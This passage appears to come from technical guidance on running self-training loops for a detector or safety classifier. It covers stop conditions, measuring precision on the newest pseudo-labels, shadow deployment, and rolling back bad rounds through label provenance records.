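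| False alarms exceed the agreed number | Raise the threshold and retest, or reject | Buying recall with false alarms |
| Confidence rises for two rounds but audited recall at a fixed false-alarm rate does not | Stop the loop | Fitting its own mistakes |
| The share of one label changes sharply without a known change in traffic | Pause and have people check a sample | Sudden collapse or self-poisoning |
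| The candidate does no better than the control for two rounds | Stop, or find new anchors | Further training that teaches nothing new |

The developer has to measure precision on the newest labels alone. NELL's precision over all its accepted facts was still about 81% after 44 rounds, although only 71% of the facts from the second 22 rounds were right. With 100 checked labels, a measured precision of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the developer should set the precision floor high enough to allow for that.

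A candidate can pass every check and still fail in use, for example because attackers find a new disguise. Running it beside the current detector for a while, without letting it block anything, can reveal some problems. The developer also needs to keep each earlier version with its threshold, so reverting to one takes minutes.

A rollback should remove the bad round's labels as well as restore the old model, or the next version will learn from those labels again. Every pseudo-label should therefore carry a record of the model version and round that produced it, so that the developer can remove the whole batch and any later labels that depended on it. Another option is to leave the detector's weights unchanged. *LiSA* (2026) keeps a base safety classifier fixed and stores what it learns from user reports in a separate memory, where a developer could delete a bad rule without retraining.
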